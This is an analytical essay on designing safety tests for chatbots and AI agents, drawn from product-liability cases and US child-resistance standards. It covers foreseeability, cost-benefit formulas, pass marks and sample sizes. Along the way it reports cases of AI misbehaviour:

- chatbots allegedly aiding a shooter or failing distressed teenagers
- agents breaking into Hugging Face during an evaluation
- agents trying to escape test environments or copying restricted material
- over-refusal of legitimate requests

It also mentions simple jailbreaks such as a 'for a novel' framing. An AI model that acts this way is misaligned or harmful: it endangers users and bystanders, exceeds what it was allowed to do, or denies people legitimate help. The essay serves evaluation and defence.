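In system cards, scores for single replies and scores for whole conversations can differ even when a model's safeguards have not weakened. In the example, the same model would score 99.5 per cent if the evaluator scored replies and about 61 per cent if the evaluator scored whole conversations of 100 risky messages. A multi-turn test may also use harder questions. A lower multi-turn score is evidence that safeguards weaken during a conversation only if the questions and the scoring stay the same.

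The judge in *Benavides* ruled on a related point when Tesla's expert wanted to use crash tests to show the jury that other 2019 cars could not have avoided the collision. She excluded tests in which the cars approached a target from behind in their own lane, in daylight, at 25 miles per hour, because they gave no insight into McGee's crash, in which he hit the side of a parked vehicle at night at about 60. She admitted the tests done at night, at about the right speed and against the side of a vehicle. Her ruling concerned attempts to recreate a particular accident, so it would not automatically exclude a developer's routine pre-release tests. But a developer that used its single-prompt scores to answer a case like *Raine* could expect the other side to make the same objection.

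Single-prompt tests are still useful because they take few resources, are easy to repeat and can cover many topics. If a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to a first message, one prompt is enough to find the fault. Testing 300 conversations of 300 messages each would require 90,000 replies, which someone would have to score. A developer could reasonably use single prompts to check a wide range of dangers and keep long conversations for those that build up over time.

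### Seven situations

**Length of use** is the easiest to vary. An evaluator can ask the same risky question after one message, after fifty and after several hundred, and spread some conversations over simulated weeks. A developer whose usage records show that many users go on for hours has little excuse for stopping its tests at ten messages.

Memory needs its own tests because one conversation can affect the next. A simulated user might mention on Monday that he is fourteen and has stopped eating, then ask on Thursday for a strict diet. The evaluator can run Thursday's conversation with memory on and off. If the model uses memory to sound closer to the boy but not to be more careful with him, it has a fault that neither conversation would reveal on its own.

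People often express distress indirectly. If the simulated user says outright that she is suicidal, the test checks only whether the model recognises an explicit statement. According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine first wrote about loneliness and feeling nothing after a death in the family. Some simulated users should therefore begin with ordinary requests and gradually become distressed, while others, following *Larsen*, should already be in crisis when the conversation starts.

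People who rely on advice may act on it without checking, as McGee expected his car to stop for him. One example is the child who mixes cleaning products because the homework chatbot recommended them. Evaluators can test for this by having a simulated user say she is about to do what the model suggests, then checking whether the model adds the warning it left out. But simulated users are a poor guide to how much real people trust a chatbot, so for this situation developers should also watch volunteers use it.

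*Garcia* centred on role-play in which a boy talked to fictional characters and to one presented as a therapist. An evaluator can test whether the model treats a dangerous request differently when it is made inside a story. It is at least as important to test whether the model stops playing the character when the user lets slip something real, such as his age or a plan to hurt himself.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. Ordinary customers find tricks like this and pass them on, as Tesla owners did when they wedged oranges into their steering wheels to fool Autopilot, so developers should not dismiss jailbreaks as sabotage. Once a jailbreak is circulating publicly, a developer should expect teenagers to copy it. Evaluations should at least cover public jailbreaks and simple attempts such as claiming that a question is for a novel. A method that takes an expert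 weeks to find belongs in security testing and is weaker evidence of what ordinary users will do.

When an agent acts autonomously, the user may not be watching. People hand over tasks like clearing an inbox or booking a holiday so that they don't have to watch, so an evaluator cannot count on anyone noticing a mistake. The tests should give the agent ordinary instructions and realistic access to tools inside a closed environment, then check whether it stops to ask before doing something harmful or irreversible. They should also include other agents, because OpenAI's agents were working in large numbers when they broke into Hugging Face.

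These situations also occur together, and a model could pass a separate test for each of the seven but still fail when they overlap. The Raines describe a sixteen-year-old in distress who had spent months using a system with memory and had come to depend on it. If each situation is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations, far too many to test thoroughly with every group of users. The obvious ones to test first are those that have already appeared in lawsuits and incident reports.

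## Deciding which risks are too remote to test for

A developer that combines every foreseeable group with every foreseeable situation will have far more tests than it can run. Foreseeability ought to shorten the list, but it may not do so for a very popular product if anything that somebody somewhere will do counts as foreseeable. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, puts the chance that somebody will deliberately misuse a widely available product at about 100 per cent. Similarly, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be used by almost every kind of person, in almost every kind of trouble.

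*Moran v. Faberge* quotes William Prosser, a leading writer on torts, who observed that almost nothing is entirely unforeseeable, because even the most freakish accident has a slight chance of happening. He added that nothing is entirely foreseeable either, because nobody can predict an event in every detail. Courts have tried to find a usable standard between these extremes.

### Reasonable to expect or merely conceivable

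In July 1963, four-year-old Teresa Winnett was visiting her grandfather's farm when she put her fingers on the slow-moving belt of a forage wagon, which carries animal feed. The belt pulled them under the wagon's steel end. According to her complaint, the manufacturer had fitted no guard or warning signs.

In *Winnett v. Winnett* (1974), a majority of the Supreme Court of Illinois dismissed an injured four-year-old's claim against a farm machine's manufacturer without a trial. The majority defined foreseeability as what is "objectively reasonable to expect, not merely what might conceivably occur". It thought a manufacturer need not expect adults to let a child that young approach the machine while it was running and touch its belt.

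Evaluators need this distinction, but the case also shows how hard it is to apply. Justice Goldenhersh dissented, arguing that the question was whether somebody might get hurt touching an unguarded mechanism, and that a jury should answer it. The same court later classed the three-year-old in *Calles* as a foreseeable user of a lighter. The two decisions are consistent if small children are much more likely to find a lighter at home than to reach a working forage wagon, but that might not be true for children in farming families.

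In a later Illinois case, a two-year-old's leg went into a grain auger, also on his grandfather's farm. According to Quimbee's *Richelman v. Kewanee Machinery and Conveyor Co*, the engineer who designed the auger testified that he had based the gap between its guard bars on his own size 12 shoe. The jury found for the child, and the manufacturer appealed, relying on *Winnett*. According to LexPlug's *Richelman v. Kewanee Machinery & Conveyor Co*, the appeal court distinguished *Winnett* because the 4⅝-inch gap was dangerous for any adult with a narrower foot than the engineer's, as well as for a small child.

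An evaluator should therefore check whether the same fault could hurt other people before excluding a group as too remote. Very few ten-year-olds may ask a chatbot to plan a week-long fast, but a chatbot that writes such a plan without asking about age or health also endangers teenagers, diabetics and people recovering from eating disorders. A developer that tests only with conversations its own staff would have repeats the engineer's mistake with the shoe.

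The phrase "reasonable to expect" does not by itself give consistent answers. *Moran* lists one decision that a maker of cleaning fluid could not foresee a housewife splashing it into her eye, and another that let a jury decide whether a paint maker should have foreseen paint getting into the eye of a painter's helper. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that courts have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that a young person might rock a vending machine until it falls.

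In *Tinder v. Illinois Power Co* (2001), the Illinois Appellate Court called foreseeability important but "not determinative" of whether a defendant owes a duty. It also listed the likelihood of injury, the burden of guarding against it and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant. These factors are more useful than foreseeability for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because a harm can be certain to happen to somebody and still be too unlikely for any one user, too minor or too expensive to test for.

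### Small percentages and large numbers

*Moran* quotes a comment to section 395 of the Second Restatement about especially sensitive users. Under that comment, a manufacturer may have to take precautions for them if its product contains an ingredient to which "any substantial percentage of the population" is allergic or otherwise sensitive.

When a product has a very large number of users, the percentage affected is a poor guide to whether a risk is too remote to test for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI describes such conversations as extremely rare. But Dataconomy (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly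 users at the time, and 0.15 per cent of 800 million is 1.2 million people. The Australian Psychological Society puts the number showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000.

These figures come from OpenAI's detection system and are not diagnoses. OpenAI says the system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and the two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The system will also miss people who hide their distress. Even if half of the 1.2 million were false alarms, 600,000 people would remain in a single week. An evaluator should count people as well as percentages, because 0.15 per cent of a product's users could be three people or more than a million.

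Under tort law's thin-skull rule, somebody who wrongfully injures another person must pay for the whole injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile and the injury was much worse than anyone would have expected. The rule determines how much a defendant owes once liability is established, not which people the defendant had to plan for, so it does not require a developer to write a separate test for each rare condition. It does affect the estimate of how much harm a fault could cause, because some of the people hurt will be fragile and their injuries will be expensive.

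### Calculating what a test is worth

The best-known way to weigh a risk against a precaution comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier and no one else was aboard.

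In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless. He reasoned that the owner was at fault if *B*, the burden of adequate precautions, was less than *P*, the probability that the barge would break away, multiplied by *L*, the loss if it did. Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour. He left open whether the barge needed one at night. A developer's obligations could similarly change if it starts offering schools an AI assistant built for offices.

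The formula needs an adjustment for testing. A bargee can call for help, but a test prevents nothing unless it finds a fault that the developer can fix. No court has adopted the following version, but it follows the same reasoning. A test is worth running if

*C* < *f* × (*r* × *PL* − *B*)

where *C* is the cost of the test and *f* is the chance that the model has the fault and the test finds it. *PL* is now the total harm to be expected from the fault while the model is in service. *B* is the cost of the fix, and *r* is the share of the harm that the fix would prevent.

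Suppose a chatbot sometimes stops directing suicidal users to help late in a long conversation. It has 1.2 million suicidal users a week, as in the ChatGPT estimate, and the developer expects to replace the model after 26 weeks. That makes 31.2 million user-weeks, each being one person at risk for one week. The harm figures have to be invented. If the fault causes one additional serious injury per million user-weeks, it will cause about 31 injuries. At $1 million each, *PL* is $31.2 million.

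OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. If a similar fix prevented the same share of the injuries, it would save about $20.3 million, or $18.3 million after the fix's $2 million cost. If the test has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault, it is worth about $1.8 million. The developer should run it if it costs $200,000, and could justify running it at several times that price.

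The invented injury rate matters most. With the other figures unchanged, a $200,000 test stops being worthwhile once the rate falls below about one injury per five million user-weeks. An evaluator who cannot say whether the true rate is above or below that level has not shown that the risk is too remote to test for. The evaluator could sensibly run a smaller test first and use the result to improve the estimate.

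There is better evidence for *f*. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other mental-health problems. By the company's own standard, the earlier GPT-5 model replied satisfactorily in 27 per cent of them and the updated model in 92 per cent. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so these results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. But they are strong evidence that tests for people in distress can find faults that a developer can fix, so an estimate of 10 per cent for *f* looks cautious.

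The same calculation rules out many tests. Suppose one person in 100 million has a superstition so strong that seeing a particular number in a reply could make them panic and cause an accident. ChatGPT would have about eight such users a week, or 208 user-weeks over the life of the model. At the same injury rate and cost per injury, the expected harm is $208, far less than the cost of designing a special test. Such a person will almost certainly use the chatbot, but the risk is still too remote to test for separately.

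The formula helps decide how large a test should be, as well as whether to run one. A tax tool with 2,000 users might have only three people a week showing signs of suicidal planning, if they were as common there as on ChatGPT. The expected harm over 26 weeks would be about $78. A team of clinicians and hundreds of long conversations would cost more than that, but a few single prompts to check that the tool gives a crisis number might not. The company could also ask the developer of the underlying model for its test results.

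Developers can misuse calculations like these. A developer that counts only the money it expects to pay in damages will make *L* too small, because many injured people never sue. It could also overstate the cost of the fix or estimate *f* from tests that were too easy. An outside evaluator should ask for the evidence behind each figure and recalculate with figures less favourable to the developer.

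### How broadly to describe the danger

The result also depends on how the evaluator describes the risk. In June 1969, seventeen-year-old Nancy Moran and a fifteen-year-old friend were in a Maryland basement with a lit, unscented candle. To scent it, the friend poured Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto the candle below the flame. The cologne was about 82 per cent alcohol and could ignite at roughly the temperature of the room. It burst into flames and burned Nancy's neck and breasts.

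A lower appeal court had ruled for Fabergé because no evidence showed that it should have foreseen anyone using cologne this way. Maryland's highest court disagreed and restored the jury's verdict. It was enough that Fabergé should have foreseen that cologne might come close enough to a flame in somebody's home to ignite and hurt a person nearby. The court asked whether the injury fell within a "general field of danger", however odd the events that led to it.

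The decision in *Winnett* would have been easier to criticise if the majority had described the danger more generally. "A four-year-old puts her fingers into the holes of a moving screen" sounds remote, while "somebody touches an unguarded moving belt" does not. A developer can similarly make almost any danger look remote by adding detail. Few users will be left-handed fifteen-year-olds who ask about painkillers at three in the morning after an argument with a sister. If the developer divides all distressed teenagers into groups that small, testing for each group may not justify its cost, even though testing for them together easily would.

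The opposite mistake is to describe the danger so broadly that nobody can write a test for it. A workable rule is to group people and situations when the same test could find the fault and the same fix would reduce the harm. Teenagers who mention an overdose indirectly could form one group, whatever the time of day or the cause of their distress. If the chatbot fails the test much more often with thirteen-year-olds, the evaluator can split the group.

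*Moran* also weakens the argument that AI is too unpredictable for foreseeability to work. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not ask for this, and the developer may not have expected it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the agent's independence makes it hard to establish the foreseeability and intent that liability usually depends on. They propose that courts examine the agent's observable behaviour and safety features to trace responsibility back to people, while Dickinson is more confident in existing law.

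Under the reasoning in *Moran*, it would be enough for the developer to foresee that an agent collecting information might take material it has no right to copy, even if the developer could not foresee the exact sequence of events. An evaluator can test for this by giving the agent a research task and placing restricted files within its reach, without predicting how it might get at them.

A developer has a stronger argument that a harm was unpredictable when the whole class of harm is new. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer might have argued that nobody expected a cybersecurity evaluation to end that way, but that argument is no longer credible. Developers can also look for unfamiliar classes of failure by giving agents varied tasks and watching what happens, but they cannot use foreseeability to list dangers that nobody has imagined.

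### Crimes by users

The same question is harder in the lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the attack, on guns and ammunition and on where and when he could find the most potential victims. According to the authorities, PBS News reports, it also told him that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved.

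Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026 (*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*). Her lawyers say OpenAI was negligent in making a product that could not or would not push back harder, according to Orlando Weekly. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, also sued the company (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

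OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

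OpenAI's argument is strongest on the duty to warn. To alert the police or the university, the company would have needed to recognise a threat in one person's conversations. Many hunters, novelists and worried parents ask about guns or busy places, and reporting them all would be intrusive and mostly pointless. But an evaluator planning tests before release needs to know only whether some users will ask for help planning a shooting, not whether a particular man will attack a particular campus. With so many users, some will plainly ask for that help.

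Joshi similarly says that OpenAI "knew this would happen". A court could accept that and still find that the company owed her husband no duty, because courts are cautious about holding a company responsible for somebody else's crime. In *Garcia*, another federal judge in Florida found that releasing Character.AI to the public created a foreseeable risk of harm, according to an order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That ruling only partly helps Joshi, because Sewell Setzer harmed himself, whereas the people killed in Florida had no part in the conversations.

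One reader of Wentworth's essay objects that design changes work better against careless users than against malicious ones, who can adapt to whatever safeguard the company adds. That may make a test for misuse by a determined expert less valuable, by reducing both the chance of finding a fix and the share of the harm it would prevent. The objection is weaker for requests like the ones prosecutors describe, which apparently needed no technical skill. Tests for those requests should use whole conversations, since a question about when a student union is busiest looks innocent until the user asks about ammunition.

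### Judging foresight after the event

After an event such as a shooting, people tend to judge it more predictable than they would have beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The majority in *Winnett* made a similar observation, quoting an earlier case: "In a sense, in retrospect almost nothing is entirely unforeseeable." Juries cannot avoid this problem, because they decide whether an injury was foreseeable only after somebody has suffered it.

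Evaluators face the same bias when they review a test suite after an incident. A missing test for the harm that occurred will look like an obvious omission, while many other missing tests go unnoticed. To reduce this bias, the reviewer could ask a separate panel to rate a mix of hazards without saying which one occurred. The panel would use only information available before release. This would not work for a famous case like the Florida shooting, because the panel would recognise it.

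Developers can write down in advance how they decide that a risk is too remote to test for. The record should explain how they group related dangers, what evidence they use to estimate each one's likelihood and severity, and how cheap a test must be before they run it. This makes it harder to quietly raise the standard for testing when the budget runs out. It also lets later readers distinguish risks that the developers considered and rejected from those they never considered. In Compliance Magazine describes proof of a careful process, carried out by experienced people, as the best defence when somebody sues after misusing a product.

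Even with written criteria, jurors will judge a developer's decision knowing that the harm occurred. The criteria also will not excuse a developer that ignored published research, because that research counts as part of its constructive knowledge. A developer could also choose convenient criteria, such as excluding any group below 1 per cent of users, which would leave out all 1.2 million people in the suicide estimate. A jury may also react badly to a document in which a company compares the cost of a test with the monetary value of a death. That is a reason to explain the calculation carefully rather than avoid it, because a developer that decides without one is still accepting some risk of death.

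### Catastrophes with no track record

The formula works best for harms that are common enough to count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands of people, *L* is enormous and nobody has good data for *P*. Reasonable experts could disagree about *P* by more than a factor of 1,000. If the loss would be $10 billion, a probability of one in a million gives an expected harm of $10,000, while one in a thousand gives $10 million.

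Working backwards is easier. A $1 million test is worth running if it has more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion. The evaluator can then ask whether anybody has convincing evidence that the chance is lower. This calculation leaves out the cost of the fix, which could be very high if the only safe option is to withhold the model. But the developer can wait for the test result before deciding whether to pay that cost.

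A lack of past disasters is weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely. *In Compliance Magazine* suggests that a long period without a particular misuse is probably the best evidence that the misuse is not reasonably foreseeable, which is sensible for frequent, small accidents. But in *Moran*, Tigress cologne had gone 27 years without an accident, and the court said the jury could consider that history but did not treat it as a complete defence. If the chance of an accident is the same every year, 27 years without one rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual chance above about 10 per cent. Four years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 53 per cent.

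AI developers often have even less history because they replace their models frequently. An evaluator can learn more by testing the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, for example by measuring whether a model usefully helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails, are also evidence about *P*.

The company's own exposure is a poor measure of *L* in these cases. The reader who objected to Wentworth's essay also pointed out that the damage from malicious use has practically no upper limit, so a single event could bankrupt a company whose product was otherwise beneficial. A developer worth $5 billion could not pay for a $50 billion disaster and might budget for testing as if the damage were only $5 billion, so the evaluator should set *L* at the full $50 billion.

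## Building test groups and setting pass marks

A developer that decides to test for a risk has to choose who or what will stand in for the users and how many failures it will accept. CPSC, the US regulator behind the toy rules, made both choices when it set numerical tests for medicine bottles and cigarette lighters, with small children as the foreseeable users.

### Caps for children and adults

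The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* rules require child-resistant packaging for products such as aspirin, turpentine and some furniture polishes. The packaging must be significantly difficult for children under five to open but not difficult for "normal adults" to use.

Testers begin with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. They seat them in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school, and ask each child to open a package. After five minutes, a tester opens another package in front of any pair that has not finished, without explaining how it works. The tester also tells any children who have not used their teeth that they may, then gives the pair five more minutes. To pass, the package must keep out at least 85 per cent of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80 per cent for the full ten minutes.

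Testers need only 50 children to judge a very good or very bad package. If the result is unclear, they add 50 more at a time, up to a maximum of 200.

| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass | Fail | Openings in full 10 minutes: pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
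| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

Two-year-olds account for almost half of poisoning incidents, and some commenters wanted the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to test packaging only on the children most at risk. CPSC refused in *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) because this would leave older children unprotected. It acknowledged that its own panel omits children aged 52 to 59 months, the most capable children under five.

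The same 1995 document changed the adult test. Until then, the panel had been 100 people aged 18 to 45, and 90 of them had to open and properly close the package within five minutes. Many caps that met this standard were still hard to use. When 800 people in that age range tried typical designs, 22 to 64 per cent found them difficult, depending on the type.

People dealt with difficult caps in ways that put children at risk. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container and 232 had fitted an ordinary cap instead. Depending on the group, 42 to 59 per cent gave difficulty as the reason. In another study, 17 per cent of the medicines that young children had swallowed had come in child-resistant packaging but were no longer in a properly closed child-resistant package when the child got to them.

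CPSC therefore replaced the younger adults with 100 people aged 50 to 70 for most products. At least 90 of them must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. The change was meant to protect children, because a cap that an older person can manage is more likely to stay on the bottle.

Some companies objected that older people were not "normal adults". One proposed leaving out older people who could not open the package, and CPSC replied that every package would then get a perfect score. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by dismissing anyone a chatbot serves badly as an unusual user.

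However, the test excludes some people. Anyone who cannot open the package in the first five minutes tries two ordinary ones, and their result does not count if they cannot open and close both. The panel therefore mainly measures the difficulty that the safety feature adds.

### Lighters without fuel

Since July 1994, disposable and novelty lighters sold in the United States have also had to resist operation by children under five. The test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Child Resistance* uses a panel of 100 children of the same ages as in the packaging test, about two-thirds of them boys. Each child gets a surrogate lighter, which has no fuel and gives a sound or visual signal when a real one would produce a flame. The surrogate must match the real lighter in everything that affects child resistance, including the force needed to work it. The children again have two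 five-minute periods with a demonstration in between, and a single signal of any length counts as a success for the child.

At least 85 per cent of the children must fail to operate the lighter. The lighter passes if no more than 10 of the first 100 children succeed, and it fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 succeed, testers recruit a second panel of 100, and the lighter passes if no more than 30 of the 200 children succeed.

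A pass proves less than the 85 per cent mark suggests. Suppose that exactly 15 per cent of all children of this age could operate a lighter within ten minutes. If X₁ and X₂ are the numbers who succeed in the two panels, the lighter's chance of passing is

P(X₁ ≤ 10) + Σ P(X₁ = *k*) × P(X₂ ≤ 30 − *k*), for *k* from 11 to 18.

A lighter right at the limit would therefore pass about 54 per cent of the time, while one that 10 per cent of children could operate would pass about 99 per cent of the time, and one that 20 per cent could operate about 4 per cent. A pass is therefore good evidence that fewer than one child in five could operate the lighter. This assumes that the children's results are independent, but the two children in a pair may show each other what to do. The test also gives children only ten minutes to try, and a child at home may have much longer.

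According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), CPSC also considered pass marks of 80 and 90 per cent. It expected an 80 per cent mark to reduce safety benefits by more than it reduced costs, and thought many manufacturers could not meet a 90 per cent mark. It estimated that the standard would add about 20 cents to the price of a lighter and cost the public about $90 million a year, against benefits of $205 million to $270 million. It recognised that some adults might find the new lighters awkward and switch to matches, which would reduce the benefit.

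Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, checked whether fires had decreased. They compared fires children started with cigarette lighters in 1985–87 and 1997–99, using children of five and over as a comparison group because the standard was not designed to stop them. In the earlier period, under-fives started 80 of the fires in the sample and older children 33. In the later period, under-fives started 144 and older children 154. The later sample was larger, so the raw totals are not directly comparable. If both groups' counts had grown at the same rate, under-fives would have started about 373 fires in the later sample (80 × 154 ÷ 33).

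After adjusting for population changes, Smith and colleagues estimated that the standard had reduced fires started by under-fives by 58 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 38 to 77 per cent). They estimated that it prevented about 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998 alone. These estimates hold only if nothing else affected younger children more than older ones. Still, this is unusually strong evidence that legally requiring products to pass a test built around an unintended user can save lives.

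The study also found weaknesses that the laboratory test could not detect. Investigators collected 59 child-resistant lighters from fires that under-fives had started, and somebody had disabled the safety feature on 13 of them. The standard also left out the long lighters used for barbecues, because nobody had recognised them as a hazard to children when work on the standard began. In 1998, under-fives started an estimated 800 fires with these lighters, killing about 20 people. CPSC introduced a separate standard for them in 2000.

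### Adapting the tests to chatbots

The lighter test gives real children a dummy lighter, while evaluators who use simulated users test a real chatbot with a simulated child. They have good reason to simulate the child, because a conversation has no equivalent of removing the lighter's fuel. If the danger is a reply that encourages self-harm, a real teenager who reads it has already been exposed. Agents are easier to make safe for testing, since an evaluator can give them a fake inbox and a bank account with no money in it.

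The requirement that a surrogate match the real product is still useful. An evaluator should test the chatbot with the same filters, memory, age settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that users will get. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. They reached the chatbots through APIs, the connections programmers use, and wrote their own instructions for talking to teenagers because many companies keep theirs private. This let them compare the models on equal terms, but the apps on teenagers' phones may behave differently.

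Choosing who represents the group is harder for chatbot evaluators than it was for CPSC. A cap that keeps out most four-year-olds will probably keep out most two-year-olds, so testing children near the top of the age range covers the younger ones too. But a chatbot that is safe for teenagers may be unsafe for younger children, so evaluators need a separate group for each. They also should not copy the rule in both standards that excludes children whose illness or disability would interfere with the test, because people in a mental-health crisis are among the most important for the suite to cover.

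What counts as a failure should depend on how much harm it could do. In tests of packaging that holds pills in individual blisters, a child defeats the packaging by getting at more than eight pills or at enough to seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever number is lower. Similarly, a single reply that explains a method of suicide could count as a failure, while flattery might count only if it continues through several replies.

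A chatbot can also fail by missing a warning sign. Mock and colleagues used 22 criteria that covered both harmful replies and missed warning signs, and graded replies as pass, partial or fail. An evaluator needs to decide before testing whether a partial grade counts as a pass. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager, many replies improved only from fail to partial, so a system could look much safer if partial grades counted as passes than if they counted as fails.

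The 85 per cent mark would be far too lenient for the most serious harms. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with its chatbot. A chatbot that mishandled 15 per cent of those cases would fail 180,000 people a week. CPSC's method of choosing the mark is more useful than the number. The agency compared stricter and looser marks by the injuries they would prevent, their cost and whether manufacturers could meet them. A chatbot developer can do the same for each kind of harm and publish its reasons.

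### What protection costs everyone else

Most chatbot safeguards also affect people they were not designed for. A nurse may ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller, a novelist may need a convincing overdose scene, and a mother may want to know how teenagers hide self-harm. An evaluator could collect several hundred legitimate requests like these, have adults who would make such requests check the wording, and count how often the chatbot refuses or gives an answer too vague to use.

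Following the example of the packaging test, the evaluator should run these requests with the new safeguard on and off. If the chatbot refuses 12 per cent of them with the safeguard and 4 per cent without it, the safeguard adds 8 percentage points to the refusal rate. The developer can set a limit on that increase before testing, just as CPSC requires that 90 per cent of older adults be able to use the package. Without such a limit, a chatbot could pass every child safety test by refusing to answer anyone.

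Excessive refusals can also put children at risk. Adults who are refused an answer may lie about their profession, switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards or turn off the protection on a shared tablet. A child who later uses that tablet is unprotected, much like one who finds a medicine bottle with its cap off.

Companies can reduce the burden of child protections on adults by offering them a separate version. Packaging law already lets a manufacturer sell one size of a non-prescription product in ordinary packaging if the label says it is for households without young children. An adult mode for a chatbot works on the same principle, but it needs an effective age check. The alternative under Adam's Law is to protect every user like a child, which leaves adults with the full burden.

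### How many conversations to run

The number of conversations needed depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to rule out. If *n* independent conversations produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5 per cent. It is about 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

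To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The evaluator should choose the number of conversations in advance, because an evaluator who keeps adding them until the result looks good enough will pass too many systems.

Scoring errors further increase the number of conversations needed. Evaluators often use a second language model to read the conversations, and it will miss some failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, so the evaluator needs about 6,000 clean conversations. Mock and colleagues found that their scoring model matched the clinicians' majority view 91 per cent of the time. But most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 concerned the quality of a relevant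 reply, and agreement on those was lower.

Variations on the same script also provide less information than the same number of independent scripts. Mock and colleagues expanded 106 scenarios into 983 versions, many of which shared their opening messages, and ran about 900 conversations for each chatbot under each set of instructions. If a chatbot had passed all 900, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on its failure rate, while counting only the 106 scenarios would give 2.8 per cent. The right figure would be between the two, depending on how similarly the chatbot behaved across versions of a scenario.

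These numbers apply to each group in each situation. If an evaluator counts children under 13 and teenagers separately, the people listed earlier, including those who ask on somebody else's behalf, make eight groups. Testing each group in all seven situations gives 56 combinations and 168,000 conversations. At 20 replies per conversation, there are 3.36 million replies to score. Covering all 128 ways the situations can overlap would take more than three million conversations.

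Spreading 3,000 conversations across the 56 combinations requires much less testing but gives much weaker evidence about each combination. If no conversation fails, the average failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But each combination has only about 54 conversations, so the rate for distressed teenagers in long conversations could still be around 5 per cent.

A better plan is to start with a small test of every combination. Sixty conversations for each would take 3,360 in total and have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing any given failure that occurs in one conversation out of 20. The evaluator can then use the previous section's calculation of what a test is worth to choose where to look for rarer failures. Increasing six combinations to 3,000 conversations each would bring the total to 21,000, an eighth of the number needed to test every combination that heavily. Teenagers who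 mention suicide would be an obvious choice for the larger tests, while older people asking for recipes would be included only if the small test turned up something unexpected.

If the small test finds a serious fault, the developer should fix it before anyone pays for a larger test. The evaluator then has to start again with new conversations, because the old ones came from the system before the fix, and the developer may have fixed only the examples it saw.

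Testing many combinations also produces some lucky passes. If all 56 had a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about three of them would complete 3,000 conversations without a failure. An evaluator who needs to be confident about every combination at once has to run more conversations for each.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

All these calculations are based on conversations with simulated users, and real people may behave differently. Running 30,000 conversations instead of 3,000 makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error introduced when, for example, simulated teenagers don't talk like real ones.

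Mock and colleagues simulated teenagers more carefully than a developer who simply tells a model to act like a child. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation, partly by writing cases based on their experience of teenagers' mental health. A language model then wrote the teenager's messages, adapting them to the chatbot's replies. In a small comparison, clinicians rated the chosen model's messages "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. However, no teenagers checked the messages. Each conversation also stopped after at most 20 exchanges, so the results provide little evidence about prolonged use.

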